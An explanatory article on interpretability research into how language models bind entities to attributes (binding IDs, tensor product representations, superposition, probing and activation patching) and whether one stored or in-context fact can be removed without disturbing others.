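# How neural networks represent relations and bindings between entities, and whether one relation can be removed alone

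## What is a relation, and what would it take to remove just one?

A relation is a kind of link that can hold between two things. *Lives in* links a person to a place, and *official language* links a country to a language. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle such links all the time, drawing some from the text a user has just typed and others from training. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, has gathered a fair amount of evidence on how the networks represent these links. It is harder to tell whether an engineer can remove one link and leave everything around it in place. This matters in practice because facts go out of date, and a developer may want a model to lose one dangerous piece of knowledge without losing the whole subject.

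If a text says "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome," a model asked where Bob lives must answer Rome. Both cities appear in the text, and the model can link Rome to Bob only through the second sentence, because nothing about Rome itself connects it to him. A trained model can also say, without any text, that Paris is in France, that its language is French and that it is in Europe. These are separate answers about one city, and a question about the language must get the answer French, not France.

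An entity is a person, place or thing that facts are about. Facts are usually written in a notation from databases, as triples (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, country, France). For example, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests models on triples about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The object is an attribute of the subject, so France is the attribute that Paris has under the relation *country*. Binding is the link inside the network that marks which attribute belongs to which entity.

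"Removing a relation" can mean erasing *country* for every city or erasing only the triple (Paris, country, France). The second is more delicate, because the model should stop placing Paris in France but still place Rome in Italy.

### The binding problem

If a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, a red square next to a blue circle switches on all four units, and so does a blue square next to a red circle. The network's description is (1, 1, 1, 1) both times, so you can't tell from it which colour goes with which shape. The text about Alice and Bob has the same problem, because a list containing Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome would fit just as well if the two had swapped cities.

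Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of this problem back to Rosenblatt in 1961. The name comes from neuroscience, where the problem is how the brain joins colour, shape and texture into one object. Greff and his co-authors argue that ordinary networks are poorly suited to solving it. Architecture and weights largely determine how information flows through a network, and both are fixed by the end of training, so the network has little ability to combine features in new ways for each input.

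Language models bind fairly well, up to a point. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) first tested models on separate statements such as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models answered questions about who did what almost perfectly. The paper then tested combined statements such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," where the single word "food" must be linked to both Alice and Bob. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, barely beat chance, and several much larger open models often failed as well. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly. The bag-of-features picture is therefore wrong for current models, but their binding mechanism has limits that appear even in quite simple grammar. One candidate for that mechanism is the binding ID, an abstract tag shared by an entity and its attribute.

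### In-context facts and stored facts

Alice's home is an in-context fact. The model gets it from the prompt and holds it only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that prompt. Paris's country is a stored fact, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these two kinds of storage activation memory and parametric memory.

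There is good evidence that the two behave differently. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models (trained them further) on facts about fictional people worded in one order, then asked for them in the other. In one run, a small model trained with the description before the name reached 99.9% accuracy in that order and zero in reverse. When the statement was in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly in 96.7% to 100% of cases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole training set in the prompt, and found the same difference. However, when the reversed fact belonged to a larger set of connected, consistent facts, the fine-tuned model did beat chance, perhaps because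 it could reach the answer through other sentences.

Researchers disagree about why stored facts are so one-sided. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes this mainly to the left-to-right order in which these models predict text, rather than to a failure to grasp the relation. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) showed that small transformers can learn reversal when each entity has its own single vector instead of a name spelled out in tokens. The models then ranked the correct answer at or near the top. Wang and Sun conjecture that with ordinary names, the model fails to link an entity that appears as a subject to the same entity when it appears as an object.

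Training a model to reverse facts correctly does not seem to merge the two directions either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models with methods that produce correct reversals, then compared the internal states for a fact and its reverse. The states stayed far apart. In one of the two training set-ups, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. The test would miss a nonlinear link, but the results suggest that what a person counts as one fact may be stored in the weights as two, which matters to anyone who wants to delete it.

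Both kinds of fact can also bear on the same question. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended more towards the memorised answer. But changing only the wording of the question could shift the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model. A test of whether a fact has been removed from the weights has to control for this effect of wording.

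### Inside a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel, and each head derives three shorter vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to sum the values and writes the result into the current position. For example, if the prompt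 ends "Bob lives in", a head whose query at the last position matches the key at an earlier "Rome" will copy the value from "Rome" to the last position, so the model can answer.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to map it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge.

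That division roughly matches the two kinds of fact. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reviews work that places stored facts in the MLP layers and attributes the use of in-context facts to copying by attention. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested activated different heads for recalling stored knowledge and for understanding the context. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" swapped roles after a slight change in how strongly the prompt and memory conflicted.

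Much of the research on relations treats the residual stream as a vector space in which directions can represent features. One direction might represent "is in France", and the length of a vector's projection onto that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. A subspace is a set of such directions. The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation with known exceptions. A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that models represent more features than the space has dimensions.

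If superposition is right, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which makes it difficult to remove one feature without changing others. Let u and v be two feature directions of length one. Subtracting c times u from the vector also lowers the reading along v by c(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. A space cannot hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Because of this overlap, called entanglement, some edits must also change other features.

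Weights can leak in a similar way. Wang and Sun work out what one training step does to two concepts, a and b, that the same MLP layer produces from hidden activations α and β. With training loss L and step size η, the change in a is

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended update for a. The second is interference from b's update, which disappears only when α and β don't overlap. They worry that two people with similar names activate overlapping neurons, so learning something about one disturbs what is stored about the other.

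### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict "Paris" from the vector at Alice's position, the vector contains that information, but the information may not affect the model's answer. The probe might be detecting something that only correlates with the property, or later layers might not use it. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels guards against a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

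Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on "Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris." and records the activations at some position. The researcher then runs the model on the original text, inserts the recorded activations at the same position and lets the run continue. If the model's answer for where Alice lives changes to Rome, the patched activations carry information that the answer depends on. The size of the effect is the difference between the normal and patched runs in some score, such as how much more likely the model is to output Paris than Rome.

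Bogdan and Lindsey show how much the results of probing and patching can differ. They had Qwen3-32B read 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, and trained a probe on a middle layer. From the sentences about one character, the probe could read that character's trait and, with high accuracy, the previous character's trait. They then gave the model short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character's name was. Patching Alice's own tokens changed the answers. Patching Bob's tokens, where Alice's trait was also readable, had almost no effect on them. Yet patching those same tokens did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?", so information can affect the answer to one question without affecting the answer to another.

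Other work supports this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Switching off the features common to both flipped the output far more often than switching off features that only the probe used. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the opposite mismatch: patching some middle-layer positions changed the count even though probes could read little there. A weak probe therefore doesn't prove that a location is harmless to edit. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer after an intervention doesn't prove the information was unused either, because the model may have a second route to the same answer.

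### The checks for a clean removal

Suppose someone claims to have removed (Paris, country, France) from a model. The claim holds up only if all of the following are true.

- The target fact is gone: the model no longer gives France as the country of Paris, whatever form the question takes.
- The subject's other relations stand, so the language of Paris is still French.
- The same relation still works for other subjects. Rome is in Italy, and Lyon is still in France.
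- The model still recognises the entity, and treats Paris as the city it was before.
- Facts that follow from the removed one change with it.

The requirements are much the same for the text about Alice and Bob. After an edit removes the relation between Alice and Paris, the model must still place Bob in Rome and be able to answer questions about the other facts given about Alice.

A test in a single question format is weak evidence that a fact is gone, because a model can lose the fact in one format and keep it in others. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that support one fact in one format, such as an open question or a true-or-false statement. Each set had to be necessary (switching it off destroys the answer), sufficient (restoring it alone brings the answer back) and specific (other facts and formats survive). For official languages in OLMo-2-7B,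 an open model, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changed by at most 8%. The search rewarded this separation, so the result shows that such sets exist, but not that each fact is stored only there.

Whether the model still recognizes an entity needs a separate test, because a few of the entity's other relations can seem intact even when it doesn't. For example, an edit might make the model treat Paris as Rome. The model would stop answering "France" when asked for Paris's country, but it would still name the right continent, since both cities are in Europe. Only another question on which the two cities differ would reveal the mistake.

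The requirement about facts that follow from the removed relation is the hardest to state exactly. A model that no longer places Paris in France should also leave Paris out when asked to list French cities, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit can change the forward association without changing the reverse one. It is less clear whether the model should still place Paris in Europe. That is one of the other relations the edit should preserve, but it also follows from Paris being in France, which the edit should remove. If the edit replaces France with Italy, the model should still place Paris in Europe, but if it replaces France with Japan, the model should not. If the edit removes France without replacing it, the logic of the triples doesn't determine the answer, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which answer counts as a success.

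## How can a vector store who is related to whom?

Adding the vectors for Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome does not solve the binding problem. To keep the pairs apart, the vector must also contain something that depends on which items are paired. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed doing this by multiplication, and many later schemes build on it. The scheme is simple enough that one can calculate how deleting one pair affects the others.

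### Roles and fillers

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of slots with something in each. The slots are roles and their contents are fillers. In the text about Alice and Bob, the roles could be "Alice's home" and "Bob's home", with Paris and Rome as the fillers. Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply each number in f by each number in r. The resulting table of products is the tensor product, f ⊗ r, and the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

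T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1), and the same two vectors stand for Alice's role and Bob's role, respectively. If Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, the result is a two-by-two table with ones in the top left and bottom right corners. If they swap homes, the ones move to the other two corners. Adding the four vectors instead would give (2, 2) in both cases.

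Getting a filler back out is called unbinding, and it amounts to multiplying T by some vector u:

T u = (r₁·u) f₁ + (r₂·u) f₂ + …

If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, u can be the role vector itself, because every other term vanishes. If they overlap, the result also contains parts of the other fillers, which is called crosstalk. A dual vector avoids crosstalk because its dot product is one with its own role and zero with all the others. Dual vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others (Zhang and McCoy, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*).

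Almost anything can serve as a role, including a binding ID. In a vector for Paris, the roles could be *country* and *language*, with France and French as the fillers. For a fixed role, binding is a linear operation on the filler, which is one reason to ask whether a relation might be represented as a matrix.

### Fitting the products into a fixed size

Tensor products get large quickly. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, one binding takes a million numbers, and binding the result to another role takes a billion. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so it can't grow to hold them.

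Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used circular convolution to keep the size constant. For vectors x and y of length n, entry j of the result is

zⱼ = Σₖ xₖ yⱼ₋ₖ

where the positions wrap around at the end. These are the same n² products as in the tensor product, but the method adds them together in groups, which leaves only n numbers. The price is noise. Unbinding returns something that resembles the filler, and the resemblance gets worse as the vector holds more pairs. Plate's remedy is a separate memory of known items, which replaces the noisy result with the closest match.

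A third option is to multiply each vector by a matrix and add the results, instead of multiplying the two vectors together. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas describe this method, additive matrix binding, which stores the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, with a different fixed matrix for each slot. This is much like attention, where each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrices. The match is inexact, partly because each head's matrix can carry only a small part of the vector.

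Additive binding would make removal harder, because a concept with direction v also appears along Av wherever a head has copied it into another slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token. A probe for toxic text might then pick up only the copied direction, Av. Subtracting Av would leave v in place, and v may have more influence on what the model writes next. They present this only as a plausible story.

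### One removal in numbers

Suppose a vector stores both homes and an engineer wants to delete Alice's. Alice's role is r₁ = (1, 0) and Bob's is r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both roles have length one, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Paris is f₁ and Rome is f₂, so the first column of T is f₁ + 0.6f₂ and the second is 0.8f₂.

One method is to project r₁ out of T, which removes everything that lies along Alice's role. This empties the first column and leaves 0.8 Rome in the second. The other method is to subtract the exact product, f₁ ⊗ r₁. What remains of each home depends on the vector that the rest of the network uses to read it:

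| Reading vector | Before the edit | After projecting out r₁ | After subtracting f₁ ⊗ r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's role, (1, 0) | Paris + 0.6 Rome | nothing | 0.6 Rome |
| Alice's dual vector, (1, −0.75) | Paris | −0.6 Rome | nothing |
| Bob's role, (0.6, 0.8) | Rome + 0.6 Paris | 0.64 Rome | Rome |
| Bob's dual vector, (0, 1.25) | Rome | Rome | Rome |

After the projection, a network that reads Bob's home with Bob's role vector gets Rome at 0.64 of its former strength, while one that reads with the dual vector recovers Rome intact. The edited vector is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone how much damage the edit did.

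For role vectors of length one, the other binding keeps 1 − (r₁·r₂)² of its strength, so an overlap of 0.1 weakens it by only 1%, while an overlap of 0.9 weakens it by 81%. Even a large loss may not change the answer. If the overlap is 0.6 and the city vectors are perpendicular and of length one, Bob's role vector gives Rome a lead of 0.4 over Paris before the edit and 0.64 after it, so a layer that picks the city with the highest score still picks Rome. If the next layer instead responds only to signals above some threshold, the same edit could push the signal for Bob's home below it.

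The projection also clears Alice's slot only for some methods of reading it. Reading the slot with Alice's dual vector now gives a negative coefficient for Rome, so the model might become less likely to place Alice in Rome than in a city the text never mentioned.

Subtraction causes none of this damage, but the engineer has to know the filler. An engineer who wrongly believed that Alice lived in London would leave Paris minus London in the slot. The engineer can first read out the filler with Alice's dual vector and then subtract it, but the dual vector depends on all the other roles in use. Unlike subtraction, which deletes one fact, projection deletes whatever fills the role, so it is closer to erasing *country* for every city than to erasing the country of Paris.

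### When there are more features than dimensions

The example has two roles in two dimensions, so it could have used perpendicular ones. Under superposition there isn't room for that. (Older work uses the word differently: the "superposition catastrophe" that Greff and colleagues describe is a form of the binding problem.)

Write the activation vector as x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ are feature directions of length one and aᵢ is the strength of each feature. Reading feature j with a dot product gives

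x·vⱼ = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The second term is crosstalk. It stays small if only a few features are active at once and the directions are nearly perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas say researchers usually assume both conditions.

The Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular the directions can all be. Among m directions in n dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, where projecting out one direction could shrink its neighbour by less than a tenth of a percent. But small overlaps add up when many features are active. If a hundred active features of strength one each overlap a given direction by 0.03 with random sign, they typically add noise of about 0.3 to the value read along that direction.

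Dual vectors also can't exist for every role when there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors. Suppose the text adds Carol, whose role vector lies in the same plane as the other two. A vector orthogonal to Alice's role must be a multiple of (0, 1). Unless Carol's role points along Alice's, that vector reads out Carol's home together with Bob's, so no linear reader can return Bob's home alone for every possible set of cities. The decline in accuracy can still be gradual. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, described the representation as saturating gracefully as structures grow.

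Binding adds to the crowding because m features can form m² pairs, and each pair has its own direction once the products are compressed back into the original space. Wattenberg and Viégas worry that many of these pairs are too rare for automatic feature-finding methods to discover. If so, an engineer could delete the direction of every known feature and still miss the one that held the fact.

### Do trained networks bind like this?

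Ordinary networks don't have tensor products built in, but training might produce something equivalent. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector after each one. Each network had an encoder, which turned a list of up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder, which had to reproduce the list from that vector.

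McCoy and colleagues then fitted a tensor product model to the encoder's vectors. The model learned a vector for each digit and one for each role, plus a linear map from the table of products to the network's own space. The researchers chose the role scheme in advance. A digit's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its place in a tree or the digits on either side. In a "bag-of-words" scheme, every digit had the same role, so order was lost. To test the fit, the researchers replaced the encoder with the fitted model, left the decoder unchanged and measured how often the output was still correct, which they call the substitution accuracy.

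The best roles depended on what the network had learned to do. These are the average substitution accuracies for networks that read and write from left to right:

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate digits from each end | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
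| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the networks that sorted seem to have discarded it. For networks with a tree-shaped architecture, only tree positions fitted well. Networks that read in both directions matched none of the schemes and were also worse at the copying task.

The results for real sentences were much weaker. McCoy and colleagues tried to approximate four sentence encoders of the time, and for most of them a bag of words did nearly as well as any structured scheme. They suspected that the training tasks could be done with little information about sentence structure. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas still called the overall evidence mixed, citing largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

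Language models fit the scheme far better. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues applied the method to seven of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the model's vector at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was perfect with both the models' own vectors and their tensor product approximations. For complex sentences at GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy rose from 0.71 with the real vectors to 0.96 with the approximations. They attribute this to the fit removing noise from the role-filler structure in the real vectors.

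That experiment shows what a newly trained decoder can use, which may not be what the language model uses. In a more convincing experiment, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS problems in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, and replaced its vectors for the problem's tokens at every layer with tensor product approximations. With the best role scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks. In that scheme, each token's vector held one role-filler pair for the token itself and one for each earlier token.

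They also edited single pairs by subtracting one fitted product and adding another. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could move *polite* from the tourists to the economists, so that the model responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time in a task that required changing a sentence's tense, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. This use of the subtraction method is close to the removal in the worked example, because moving *polite* removes the tie between an adjective and its noun but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

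Zhang and McCoy reached a compatible result with a different method. They fitted tensor products to three language models and three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The fits explained over 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors but somewhat over 60% in the language models'. From each fit they derived probes that unbind a role with its dual vector, and these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way. They also repeated an activation patching experiment, using the fit instead of activations from a second run to compute the change for a different subject. In all three language models, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher.

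### A good fit need not be the mechanism

A formula can reproduce a network's vectors without describing how the network makes or uses them. Neither group claims that transformers compute tensor products. McCoy and colleagues also note that all the major schemes in this family, including circular convolution, are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map, so a successful fit doesn't show which of them a network uses. It also doesn't identify the roles uniquely, because a scheme that uses positions from both the left and the right would fit a network that records only positions from the left just as well.

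A probe that builds its directions from separate parts can be accurate even when the code it reads has no such parts. The clearest example is in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), which studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found 192 separate directions in it, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that built these directions from vectors for the squares and vectors for the states, and it recovered the board with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe also reached 99% on artificial codes that had no separate parts for squares and states, because every combination had its own unrelated random vector.

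Editing didn't settle the matter either, because changing a square's state through the tensor product probe or along the ordinary linear directions made the model predict the right legal moves with almost no errors. The best evidence for real structure was the geometry of the learned role vectors. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, well above the figures for the control probes. Lee and colleagues still decline to say that the model natively stores the board as a tensor product. If it does, adjacent squares have overlapping roles, and projecting out one square would damage the stored states of nearby squares more than those of distant ones.

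McCoy and colleagues partly address the problem of unrelated codes. They withheld certain role-filler pairs during fitting, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested the fit on lists that contained them. If a network gave each pair an arbitrary vector, the other pairs would not help predict the missing one. For nearly all the networks, the fits predicted unseen pairs much better than they would have in that case, though GPT-OSS's arithmetic was among the exceptions. This is good evidence that the models combine roles and fillers systematically, at least on inputs built from simple templates.

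In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who did what to whom from the full residual stream of three models, but not from a small subspace that others had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts.

The pairs are also spread over many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the word itself, replacing one filler with another still worked almost as well. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well, apparently because the vectors at other tokens still encoded its old role. Removing the relation between two words may therefore require subtracting it at every later token that carries a copy.

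## How do language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it doesn't need to pack Alice, Bob and both their homes into one vector, as Smolensky's scheme does. It could instead link each person to their home by adding matching tags to the two tokens' vectors. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found evidence for such tags, which it calls binding IDs.

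In the main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. It then has to name the city where one of them lives. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, an early language model from Meta.

### The binding ID mechanism

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The model gives the k-th pair in the text an abstract ID. The ID depends on k, but not on which person or country is in the pair.
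2. The activations at the person's token encode the name and the ID.
3. The activations at the country's token encode the country and the same ID.
4. When a question mentions Alice, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches hers.

Two binding functions make this precise. Γₑ(e, k) is the activation for entity e with ID k, and Γₐ(a, k) is the activation for attribute a with ID k. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can replace the real activations with the outputs of these functions and the model will give the same answers. Feng and Steinhardt also propose that both functions are simple sums:

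Γₑ(e, k) = fₑ(e) + bₑ(k)

Γₐ(a, k) = fₐ(a) + bₐ(k)

The content vector f represents the name or the country, and b is the ID vector. Each ID is a pair of vectors, bₑ(k) for the entity and bₐ(k) for the attribute, and the two need not be similar.

Each of these sums contains a single item and its tag, so the pairs stay separate, unlike in a plain sum of the vectors for all the people and places. The additive form is also convenient for editing, because changing b does not change f.

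### Swapping activations between texts

Researchers can test two predictions of this mechanism without knowing the ID vectors. One is factorizability, which means that only the item and its ID in a token's activations should affect the answer. Suppose a second text places Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. France and Italy are each in the first pair of their text, so they should have the same ID. If a researcher replaces France's activations with Italy's, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok.

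When Feng and Steinhardt replaced a country in LLaMA-30b, the model's answer changed for the person in that pair but not for the other person. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model gave the new answer for the new person. Asked about the original person, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidate cities. This edit removed the original person as well as the country, so it doesn't show that the relation between them can be removed alone.

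The researchers replaced activations at every layer. For names, they also replaced the activations of the next token, which carried some of the binding information. They froze every other token at its original value. In these short lists, any information the frozen tokens held about the old pairs wasn't enough to preserve the old answer. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues had poor results when they tried to move a word to a new role by editing only that word.

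The other prediction is position independence. If the model matches IDs, it shouldn't matter where in the text the activations sit. The LLaMA models use rotary position embeddings, which bring in a token's position only when attention compares two tokens, so a researcher can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until they had traded places, and the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model was biased towards whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias that can be corrected for.

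The ID could still depend on order. The model could assign IDs by counting pairs as it reads and then ignore their positions, which would make each one an ordering ID. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses a later taxonomy of positional, symbolic and reflexive binding, so the abstract ID is now one of several candidate mechanisms.

### Exchanging the IDs

Testing the additive form requires the ID vectors, and nobody can observe them directly. Adding a constant to every ID and subtracting it from every content vector would leave all the sums the same, so only differences between IDs have a definite value. For attributes, the difference between the second ID and the first is

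Δₐ = bₐ(2) − bₐ(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two binding IDs from 500 samples. For each sample, they took the activations of the second country in one text and subtracted those of the first country in another. They then averaged the results. The countries vary from sample to sample, so their content should cancel out and leave only the difference between the IDs.

They then added Δₐ to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which should exchange the two IDs. They did the same for the names. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text. To score each answer, they compared only the two candidate cities, after correcting for the model's overall preference for each.

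| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' | 0% | 3% |
| Names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the IDs on one side reversed nearly every answer, and swapping them on both sides restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is good evidence for the additive form, at least for short lists with one-word items.

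Larger models followed the predictions more closely, and Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia. The IDs also transfer between tasks. In a three-person version of the capitals task, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, the researchers replaced the differences between IDs with differences they had estimated on another task.

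| Source of the ID differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 88% |
| All names listed first, then all countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

The result for coloured shapes is the most informative because that task has no people or places. The model seems to use much the same tags for quite different kinds of pairs. Biographies were the weakest source, but each is about a sentence long, and the method was designed for single-token attributes.

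### IDs that lie close together

IDs could be a fixed set of unrelated codes or points in a continuous space. To find out which, Feng and Steinhardt used the smaller LLaMA-13b and a text with two pairs. They first gave both pairs the same ID, so the model could only guess. They then added a new ID vector to each pair, chosen from the plane spanned by the IDs of a three-pair text.

When the two new IDs were far apart, the model recovered the right pairs. It did so even when the new IDs were well outside the triangle formed by the three original ones, so the model can use IDs that it may never have assigned on its own. When the new IDs were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the model apparently needs some minimum distance to tell two IDs apart.

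The effect resembles crosstalk between overlapping roles in a tensor product. If an editor moves France's ID only part of the way and it ends up near Thailand's, the model may mix up where both people live, including the person whose home the editor meant to leave unchanged.

### A task where the model binds directly

Feng and Steinhardt found that not every pairing uses these IDs. Their exception is a multiple-choice task in which the prompt lists the options, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review and asks for the matching letter. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this task with the options placed first, so they used Tulu-13b, a model further trained to follow instructions.

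They prepared a second prompt that attached the letter A to "Negative" and C to "Positive", and copied from it only the activations at the end of each option, such as those for "ative" and the space after it. This almost completely switched the model to the second prompt's letters. Under the binding ID mechanism, the answer shouldn't have changed. The text at these tokens and each option's place in the list were the same in both prompts, so the copied activations should have contained the same word and the same ID as before.

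The activations at the end of an option must therefore include its letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Exchanging abstract tags wouldn't separate the option from its letter, because the same vector holds both. An editor would have to find the letter in that vector and remove it. It isn't clear how common direct binding is, because they demonstrate it on only one task.

### Reading whole facts from the activations

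Feng and Steinhardt's averaging method gives the differences between particular binding IDs, but not the whole subspace where the IDs lie. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for that subspace in Tulu-2-13b and used it to read complete facts out of the model.

They start with a text about two people and move the IDs to their midpoints, so that the model can only guess who lives where. They then push the two names apart along a direction x, and the two countries apart along a direction y. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right country after these pushes. It begins at 0.5 and should rise only if x and y match as tags. The matrix of mixed second derivatives,

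H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

records which directions for names go with which directions for countries. A singular value decomposition then ranks these directions by strength. A simpler approach would fit a matrix to examples of bound and unbound tokens, but the fit could capture only the IDs that occur in those examples. The derivatives cover every direction in the activation space.

The top 50 of 5,120 directions were enough to capture the binding information. Feng and colleagues tested this on texts with three people by swapping only the components of two activations along those directions. This swapped which country was paired with which person, even when one of them was the third person, although the researchers had found the directions using two-person texts. Swapping components in random subspaces never swapped the pairings without also swapping the names or countries themselves. A subspace learned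 by gradient descent, a standard method, worked for the first two people but failed for the second and third.

To read facts, the researchers train simple probes that detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. They then measure how well each detected attribute matches each name within the binding subspace, and attach it to the best match. If "Peru" matches "Alice" better than "Bob", the output is the triple (Alice, lives in, Peru).

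The method infers the relation *lives in* from the fact that Peru is a country, rather than decoding it from the activations. This works because each relation in these texts has its own type of attribute. If a text said that Alice was born in Peru and lives in Laos, the probes could link both countries to her but couldn't tell which one she lives in. The method doesn't test whether the activations also mark the relation.

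### When the readout is right and the answer is wrong

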